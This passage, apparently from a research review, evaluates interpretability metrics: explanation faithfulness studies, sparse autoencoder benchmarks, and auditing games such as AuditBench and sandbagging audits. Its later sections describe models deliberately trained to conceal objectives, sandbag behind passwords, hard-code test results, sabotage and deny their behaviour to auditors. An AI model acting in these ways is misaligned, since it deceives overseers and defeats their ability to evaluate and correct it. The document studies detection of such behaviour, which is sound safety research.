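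*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied decisions instead of predictions. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in nearly all of them the AI would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. The 2020 study recruited 1,626 people and used an AI about as accurate as they were, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

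On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on beer reviews, book reviews or law school entrance questions. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

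The study did not measure how faithful its explanations were. But one author wrote some of them by hand, without reference to how the AI had reached its answers, and people did about as well with these as with explanations calculated from the model. A convincing explanation may therefore persuade people whether or not it is faithful. This could be a hidden harm for an auditor, like torcetrapib's side effects.

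Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) came closest to a trial-level test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They compared six ways of highlighting the pixels important to an image classifier, and recorded each method's faithfulness score and how much it helped people. They recruited 1,150 participants and analysed results from the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied 15 images with the classifier's answers over three sessions. After each session, they predicted the classifier's answers to seven new images without explanations. The researchers calculated a method's usefulness by dividing its participants' accuracy by the accuracy of people who had trained without explanations.

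| Method | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Simple gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Highlights unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped people notice that the husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Explanations also helped with the leaf task. None of the six methods helped people understand the classifier's mistakes on foxes.

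Faithfulness, measured with a deletion test, had a weak and, if anything, negative relationship with usefulness, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. These results can't rule out a modest positive relationship, because each scenario included only six methods. Similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor of usefulness. Knowing that a classifier used a fox's ears doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have similar ears and the explanation doesn't identify which detail matters.

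### Automated users and written explanations

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask language models to play the user. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that these simulated users mostly solved the original task themselves. On several datasets they predicted more than 70% of a classifier's answers when they knew only the task and the names of the categories, although always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. Explanations improved predictions slightly for three of the four language models.

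Hiding the category names is meant to force the simulated user to rely on the explanation, but it introduces the second problem. The researchers tested a deliberately empty explanation that only named the category the classifier had chosen. It told the simulated user that "Class 0" meant "surgeon", for example, but nothing about how the classifier worked, and it beat every real method they tested. Replacing people with language models therefore creates another surrogate that needs checking.

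*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested leading models in seven domains and reports that observers predict a model's behavior better when they have the model's explanations of its own answers than when they don't. Anyone who can chat with a model can ask for these explanations, so the result also gives methods that examine a model's internals a stronger competitor.

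The word "faithfulness" now also covers some of these prediction tests. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) includes them among seven prominent faithfulness metrics for written explanations. Two papers that report high faithfulness may therefore have measured different things, and only one may have tested whether an explanation is useful for anything.

### A faithful copy that misses what makes a model accurate

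Another way to explain a complex model is to train a simple one to copy its outputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, did this with a small neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The copy, a linear formula, accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. Most researchers would call the formula a faithful explanation.

| Model | R-squared for actual costs |
|---|---:|
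| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula trained on actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear formula trained to copy the network | 0.67 |

The network outperformed an ordinary linear formula because of the nonlinear part of its behaviour, which the copy left out. Some of the copy's disadvantage is built into the comparison, because linear regression finds the best linear fit to its training data, and a linear formula trained on anything else can at most equal it on that data. Still, the gap of 0.11 is large for a copy with such high fidelity.

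Eshbaugh also tested a network that predicts house prices. Fidelity was about 0.65 both for homes in middle-income areas and for homes in the richest tenth, which the network had not seen in training. For the middle-income homes, the copy predicted prices much less accurately than the network. For the richest tenth, the copy was more accurate, because the network had become unreliable. The networks were small and the data simple, but the same could happen with a larger model. An explanation might account for 92% of a model's behaviour and still miss the rare cases that a safety team is looking for.

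### What a high faithfulness score establishes

Unlike a probe's accuracy, a high score on a deletion or circuit test is evidence about cause and effect inside a model. It shows that the parts named in the explanation account for most of the measured output, for the inputs and replacement values used in the test.

Some uses of explanations require evidence that they are faithful. Suppose a developer claims that a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises the danger, not because it has noticed it is being tested. If the explanation doesn't match what the model computes, the claim has no support, however sensible it sounds. Debugging also requires faithful explanations, because an engineer has to know which part of the model caused an error.

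Faithfulness is not enough even for these uses. The complete model is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, but nobody can read it. A useful explanation must leave things out, and the score doesn't show whether the omissions matter for the developer's decision. The developer would also need to know whether the explanation holds on new inputs and whether it helps the people relying on it make better decisions.

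Other uses may not require faithfulness. ROME successfully changed facts in layers where tracing had found little sign of them. An auditor looking for leads can also tolerate a rough explanation if it is easy to check.

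## Quality scores for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives an auditor thousands of features to investigate, each of which may correspond to a concept in the model. Researchers have designed many types of SAE and usually rank them by how accurately they reproduce the model's activations. Newer types are more accurate, but there is little evidence that they are more useful. Two of the other popular scores can even fall during training.

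### How an SAE works

Each number in a model's activations tends to respond to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than its activations have numbers. Researchers usually hypothesize that each concept has its own direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions.

It has two parts. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activations, x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version, which in simplified notation is

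z = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b.

E and D are tables of learned weights, a and b are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

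Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4.1), and the SAE has features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A at strength 3 and B at strength 4.1 reproduce the activations exactly. C alone at strength 5 gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71 with A and B, and 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.51 with C. Training therefore favours C, even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong.

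Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. They work out what a feature represents afterwards, by reading texts that activate it. They can also steer the model by changing a feature's strength and passing the altered activations on to the next layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Their TopK design drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

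Training an SAE to use few features can distort those features. An SAE may have a feature that is active on words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5% of them, because features for those particular words already represent the first letter. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. A feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, and an auditor could not tell from the label which deceptive answers it would miss.

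### Six scores for ranking SAEs

The most common score is reconstruction error at a given sparsity, where sparsity is the average number of features active at once. Researchers have to hold sparsity fixed because any SAE can reproduce activations better by using more features at once. Even then, a good score doesn't guarantee that the features explain anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reproduce everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for every possible set of activations.

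Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

loss recovered = (H(SAE) − H(zero)) / (H(original) − H(zero)).

H is the model's prediction error, and H(zero) is the error when zeros replace the activations. Zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor SAE looks good in comparison. The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2%, but when its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

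Automated labelling tests whether features are easy to describe. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy. Ten of the 14 are random texts, which rarely activate any given feature, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 71%.

Sparse probing starts from a known concept, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers pick the k features most associated with the concept and train a probe on those alone. High accuracy with a small k suggests that the SAE has isolated the concept.

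Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether researchers can delete one concept without damaging another. They might train a probe to distinguish professors from nurses on a dataset where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so that the probe partly learns gender. They then set the N features most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before).

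The best possible accuracy comes from a probe trained without the misleading correlation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 82% and the best possible is 95%, the score is 12/25 = 0.48.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several categories, such as professions. Researchers zero out the N features that matter most to one probe, for example the dentist probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If accuracy drops by 20 percentage points for the dentist probe and by an average of 3 points for the others, TPP is 0.17. For both SCR and TPP, "top-50" means N is 50.

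SAEBench combines these scores with a few others. One of them, RAVEL, tests whether changing an SAE's features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, used three tests to examine whether its scores can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. He also included sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

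Chanin scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any differences between the scores were noise. The right-hand column below shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, would have to be for a researcher to be 95% confident that one was better.

| Score | Average | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
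| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

For TPP top-50, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs' scores is nearly as large as the score itself. If researchers scored each SAE only once, the differences they found would mostly be noise, which averaging several runs reduces.

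Chanin trained four very different SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated labelling improved, as one would hope, but SCR top-500 and TPP top-500 fell. TPP fell for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more but rose when N was 10 or less. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of N = 10.

A score that falls during training counts against the metric only if training makes the SAE better. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could in principle separate concepts less cleanly as training goes on, which SCR and TPP are supposed to detect. But TPP rose or fell on the same SAEs depending on N, so it is hard to know which result to believe.

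Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs, three times each, to test whether the scores could detect the small design differences that researchers usually want to compare. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished differences between the designs from random variation between training runs. Four of these were basic reconstruction measures, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and one RAVEL score. The same metrics stood out when Chanin resampled the data, but three training runs per design are too few to measure precisely how well each metric separates the designs.

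He then checked whether different metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Someone choosing between two similar designs could therefore justify either one by picking a metric that favors it.

Noise and disagreement don't show which scores are right, and nobody knows the true features of a language model. Chanin therefore used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on them, each with room for 4,096 features, and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the known ones. He could not test automated labelling or RAVEL this way because artificial features have no meaning in words.

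Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs had room for. Results for the other two scores depended heavily on N.

| Correlation with the match to known features | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

SCR looks acceptable at N = 10, but when Chanin built a perfect SAE from the known features, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP should not have worked for features that the SAEs had no room for, but its correlations were higher for those features, reaching 0.75. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

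Chanin rates sae-probes the most reliable score, apart from the basic reconstruction measures. Its larger collection of datasets probably helps. However, it tests only the encoder. When he shuffled the decoder's directions, so that each feature pointed the wrong way, sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and automated labelling at 0.790, while SCR top-10 dropped from 0.208 to about zero. A researcher who chose this broken SAE for its sae-probes score would get nonsense when steering with it. SCR would have revealed the fault, although it is poor at ranking working SAEs.

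If an SAE matched the true features perfectly, a safety team would still have to find the relevant ones among thousands and recognise what they implied about the model's behaviour. Real models may also have no single correct set of features. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

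### SAEs trained on random networks

A 2018 test revealed flaws in some saliency maps by replacing the trained network with a random one. The same test can be applied to SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on Pythia-1B, a small language model, and another on the same model with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model got only slightly higher automated labelling scores than those for the random model, and they did worse on TPP.

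Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the TPP result, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy and the probes on the random model were less accurate from the start. The labelling result is harder to dismiss. A random network still carries information about the words in its input, and ordinary probes reached 84% accuracy on the random model, compared with 94% on the trained one. A feature can therefore respond to a recognisable type of text, and receive a good label, without reflecting anything the model has learned. Sparse probing and SCR distinguished the two sets of SAEs much better.

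*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the model, freezing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest. On sparse probing with five features, these SAEs scored within 3–8% of fully trained ones. A version whose decoder could change only slightly from its random initial values disturbed the model's predictions about as little as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes less.

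Training at least part of the SAE still improves its score. Chanin tested an SAE with entirely random weights, and it scored 0.745 on sae-probes, compared with 0.881 for the trained original. Without this random baseline, readers could mistake 0.745 for the score of a mediocre trained SAE.

### Whether better reconstruction brings better results

SAEBench was partly a response to researchers' reliance on reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and concluded that gains on the usual scores "do not reliably translate to better practical performance". Their main example was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small sets of features inside larger ones so that broad concepts are less likely to split into narrow ones. It was slightly worse at reconstruction than its closest rivals but scored best on five of the eight metrics.

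Two of those five metrics were SCR and TPP. If they are as unreliable as Chanin's audit suggests, that may explain a mismatch with reconstruction error, just as noise in an outcome can make a good surrogate look worthless. The Matryoshka SAE also did best on sparse probing, RAVEL and feature absorption, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on SCR and TPP. Its lead on SCR and absorption was also large, and Chanin found that metrics agree better when SAEs differ a lot.

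The size of an SAE raises a similar problem. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, scores on loss recovered and automated labelling generally improved, but absorption and SCR got worse for most types of SAE. A developer who looked only at loss recovered would choose the bigger SAE.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a trial-level test. It compared eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024, a period when reconstruction at a given sparsity improved. If reconstruction were a good surrogate, probes built on newer SAEs should also have been more accurate. Probe accuracy rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that reconstruction error may be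 a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. However, eight types are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and probing is only one of those tasks.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A score could also fail to predict usefulness because no SAE helps much with the task. Researchers have tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods for the same task.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured what SAEs add to the tools people already have. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tried five ordinary methods on the model's activations and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then added probes built from SAE features to the options and checked whether accuracy on fresh test data improved.

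Having SAE probes as an option did not improve performance on average. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, because a probe built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up misleading patterns. They found no meaningful improvement with very small training sets or with sets that had few examples of one class. SAE probes generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the training data was mislabelled or the test data differed from the training data.

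One failure was easy to trace. A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it responded to the English words and not at all to the French ones. Its label, which mentioned living rooms, gave researchers no reason to expect this.

How often SAE probes beat ordinary methods depended heavily on which methods they were compared with. SAE probes that used only the last word of a text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks, and this rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the ordinary methods use the whole text too. Some earlier successes for SAEs may also have depended on weak baselines.

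In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to a real safety problem, in which probes had to detect users who want help with something harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The prompts included harmless ones that looked dangerous, such as a request to put a harmful instruction into capital letters.

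An ordinary linear probe had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features did much worse. Combinations of about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but fell behind on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The linear probe left almost no room for improvement, so this test could hardly have shown that SAEs were better. It also doesn't show why they were worse. Harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a few features to capture, or these SAEs may have failed to learn the right features. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs had certainly lost some of the relevant information.

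*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with several other methods for steering, which here means making a model bring a given concept into its answers. The comparison used two sizes of the Gemma 2 model and samples of 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

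Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than an ordinary steering vector at both steering and detecting concepts. The 500 concepts came from published labels of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs if the labels were accurate.

In a reply titled *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest that labelling was a large part of the problem. They labelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag whose posts most reliably activated it, filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, and kept at most the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning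 that takes relatively little compute, but still fell short of prompting. They argue that prompting is an unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions.

This is evidence that AxBench underestimated SAEs. It is also mildly encouraging about scores, because features chosen only for how well they matched a tag could often steer the model towards that topic. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a good feature, and someone who needs to steer a particular concept may not find one for it. Their method also requires labelled data, which a researcher could instead use to make an ordinary steering vector.

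### The case for SAEs as a tool for discovery

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. SAEs are trained without labels, and their defenders see this as their main value for safety. A developer has no examples of a fault that nobody has imagined, but might notice an odd SAE feature that is active when the model misbehaves. None of the classification tests measures this use of SAEs, because researchers choose the concept for each test in advance.

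While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, and the cleaner data helped the linear probe too. Their negative result therefore doesn't count the SAEs' help in finding a flaw in the data. The team moved away from SAE research partly because of that result, but still considered SAEs promising for investigating mysterious failures.

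Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. They used one SAE feature to find sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct. Another feature, which responded mainly to punctuation, helped them discover that AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. They later got both results with logistic regression probes too. To interpret the punctuation probe, they ran it over 2.8 million words and word fragments of ordinary text and looked at where it responded most strongly.

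Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE considerably easier to use, because public websites already provide labelled features. They also doubted that logistic regression would work when the accidental pattern was the second or third most important one. A fair test of discovery would therefore measure what investigators find in a limited time when they don't know in advance what is there, as auditing games do.

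Such a test would depend heavily on feature labels. The usual automated labelling scores are averages over randomly chosen features, so the average can be good even when the label on the one feature an investigator needs is bad. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An investigator who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it.

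## Experiments on whether tools help auditors find hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model, and investigators who don't know what the fault is try to find it. These games are the closest thing interpretability has to controlled trials. In the largest one, the best results came from tools that don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or change the internals helped with the models that were easiest to audit but made almost no difference on the rest.

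### How an auditing game resembles a clinical trial

The simplest design compares investigators who have a tool with investigators who don't. If 9 of 20 investigators with the tool find the fault, and 5 of 20 without it do, the tool's uplift is 20 percentage points.

Investigators are blinded to the fault the researchers planted. They do know which tool they have, much as doctors in the bevacizumab trial knew which patients were receiving the drug. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can mark each answer right or wrong, which is rarely possible for a fault that arose by itself. The game is still a proxy task, since planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

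A game should also include some models without the fault. Otherwise an investigator who raises the alarm about every model will never be wrong.

### Games with human investigators

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

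Success in this game can't be attributed to interpretability alone. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that when AI agents later played the game, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were both key to winning. Inspecting the training data, as Bob did in Casper's parable, requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave investigators a harder problem, which was to detect models that hide their abilities during a test. This behaviour, called sandbagging, could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests.

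Two of the five models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that a model was hiding an ability, the red team had to show that the password raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. The other three models did not underperform in this way, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

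In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three innocent models, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. Labelling every model innocent would have been correct for three.

The blue team relied too heavily on transcripts, in which the innocent models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But double negatives also set them off, and the team found the results hard to interpret and calibrate, so it didn't know whether to trust them.

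In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But the training sometimes improved innocent models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They caution that a model with a password may be easier to fix than one that sandbags for its own reasons.

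The game can't show how much any single method helped, because there was only one blue team and it had several methods at once. The researchers later tried other methods, including SAEs and probes built specifically to detect sandbagging. Some looked promising, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

Auditors did better against models that were not trained to conceal their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the auditing methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two innocent ones.

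### AuditBench's models and tools

Human investigators can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden behaviour. AuditBench instead uses an AI agent, which can start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used two methods to train each of the 14 behaviours into the models. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is writing the expected test results directly into a program and presenting it as a complete solution.

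Many of the models readily disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked. Those trained on documents did so for about 51% of test prompts, according to the researchers' March 2026 summary. The researchers therefore trained every model to deny its behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised disclosure. With two ways of teaching the behaviour and two of teaching denial, there were four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

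The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write up to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before making its ten guesses. It worked with chat alone or with chat and one of 12 tools, which makes 13 configurations.

| Type of tool | Tools |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Prefilling, which starts the model's answer for it; user sampling, which makes the model write the user's message; text completion, which makes it continue a piece of raw text; reports from Petri, an automated auditor |
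| Scaffolded black-box | Prefilling, user sampling and text completion, with a second AI model writing 20 or 100 prompts at a time |
| White-box | Two steering vectors; SAE features; the logit lens, which reads the model's provisional predictions partway through its layers; activation oracles |

With 16 runs for each model, every configuration had 896 runs.

### Success rates with and without each tool

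Most of the black-box tools helped only when a second model wrote the prompts.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

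A success rate of 35.5% with chat alone is high for models trained to deny their behaviour. A commenter on Sheshadri and colleagues' post announcing AuditBench asked the researchers why and passed on three reasons: denial training had failed for some behaviours, ten guesses is generous, and hiding a behaviour from unusual prompts is hard.

The average for the five white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

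| How the model learned its behaviour | Denial training | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---:|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all 56 models, the white-box tools had almost no effect, but this average includes honesty steering, which did much worse than the other tools. The published figures imply that the other four white-box tools beat chat alone by about 3 points overall. Nearly all of that advantage came from the easiest group of models, where they were about 11 points better. On the other three groups, their average advantage was less than 1 point.

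Even the 11 points may be too favourable, because Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Six of those 12 belong to the easiest group, which has only 14 models, and none belongs to the groups with stronger denial training.

The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended heavily on the type of model. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but averaged only about 31% on the other two. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce them when asked to continue a text, but this helps an auditor little when no such documents exist. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger denial training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

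Sheshadri and colleagues also found an accidental fault in their first set of models. Some would finish an answer and then write the user's reply as well. They traced this to the data for the stronger denial training, in which about 11% of examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Chat-only success had been about 37% in the March summary, so the overall results changed little.

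### Activation oracles and a case where SAEs helped

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor who uses one doesn't have to interpret thousands of features.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. In one task, the oracle receives the activations from a piece of text and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is positive. In another, it receives the activation for a single word and predicts the text before or after it. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on one advanced chip, which is little computing time for the field. Researchers can then use the oracle on modified versions of the same model, as auditors need to do.

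*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how oracles can also make things up or give vague answers. They are hard to evaluate because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. It might then score well without giving an auditor any information that isn't already in the transcript.

In AuditBench, activation oracles and one of the steering vectors were the strongest white-box tools, each beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. White-box tools helped most clearly with a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation.

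| What the agent had | Runs that found the scepticism, out of 16 |
|---|---:|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| Chat and SAE features | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracles | 14 |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The SAE features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. They prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, which it otherwise had little reason to raise, and the model's answers revealed its bias. Nobody had told the agent what to look for, so this is the kind of discovery that defenders of SAEs have in mind. However, the model was one of the 12 the researchers used to adjust their tools, so the agent might do less well with SAEs on a new model.

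White-box tools did not help an auditing agent with a model that only praised Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Using scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write users' messages, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

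### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the agent. Their examples include both black-box and white-box tools.

Agents never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in the models trained on documents, but agents with the ordinary version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's answer with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

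Misleading evidence drew agents away from better lines of inquiry. A model steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults it didn't, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. Because of this, the agent did 11 points worse than with chat alone in the easiest group of models. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never considered.

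Petri's reports contained useful evidence, and they raised detection of one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But they also took the place of ordinary questioning, and detection of another behaviour, withholding information to protect animals, fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. A score for the reports alone would have missed this drop, because the drop came from questions the agent never asked. Surrogate measures in medicine can similarly miss harm that a drug does by another route.

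Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For the model that wrote expected test results into its programs, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hard-coded test results. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

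### The standalone scores used to develop the tools

Running the full agent for every design decision would have been too expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two cheaper tests to develop their tools. Both tests start from a fixed set of the tool's outputs, and no investigator chooses what to do next.

In the single-turn test, a language model reads all the tool's outputs at once and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the strong-evidence test, a language model already knows the behaviour and judges whether each output would point an auditor towards it. A tool passes this second test on a given model if at least 10% of the tool's outputs would point an auditor towards the behaviour.

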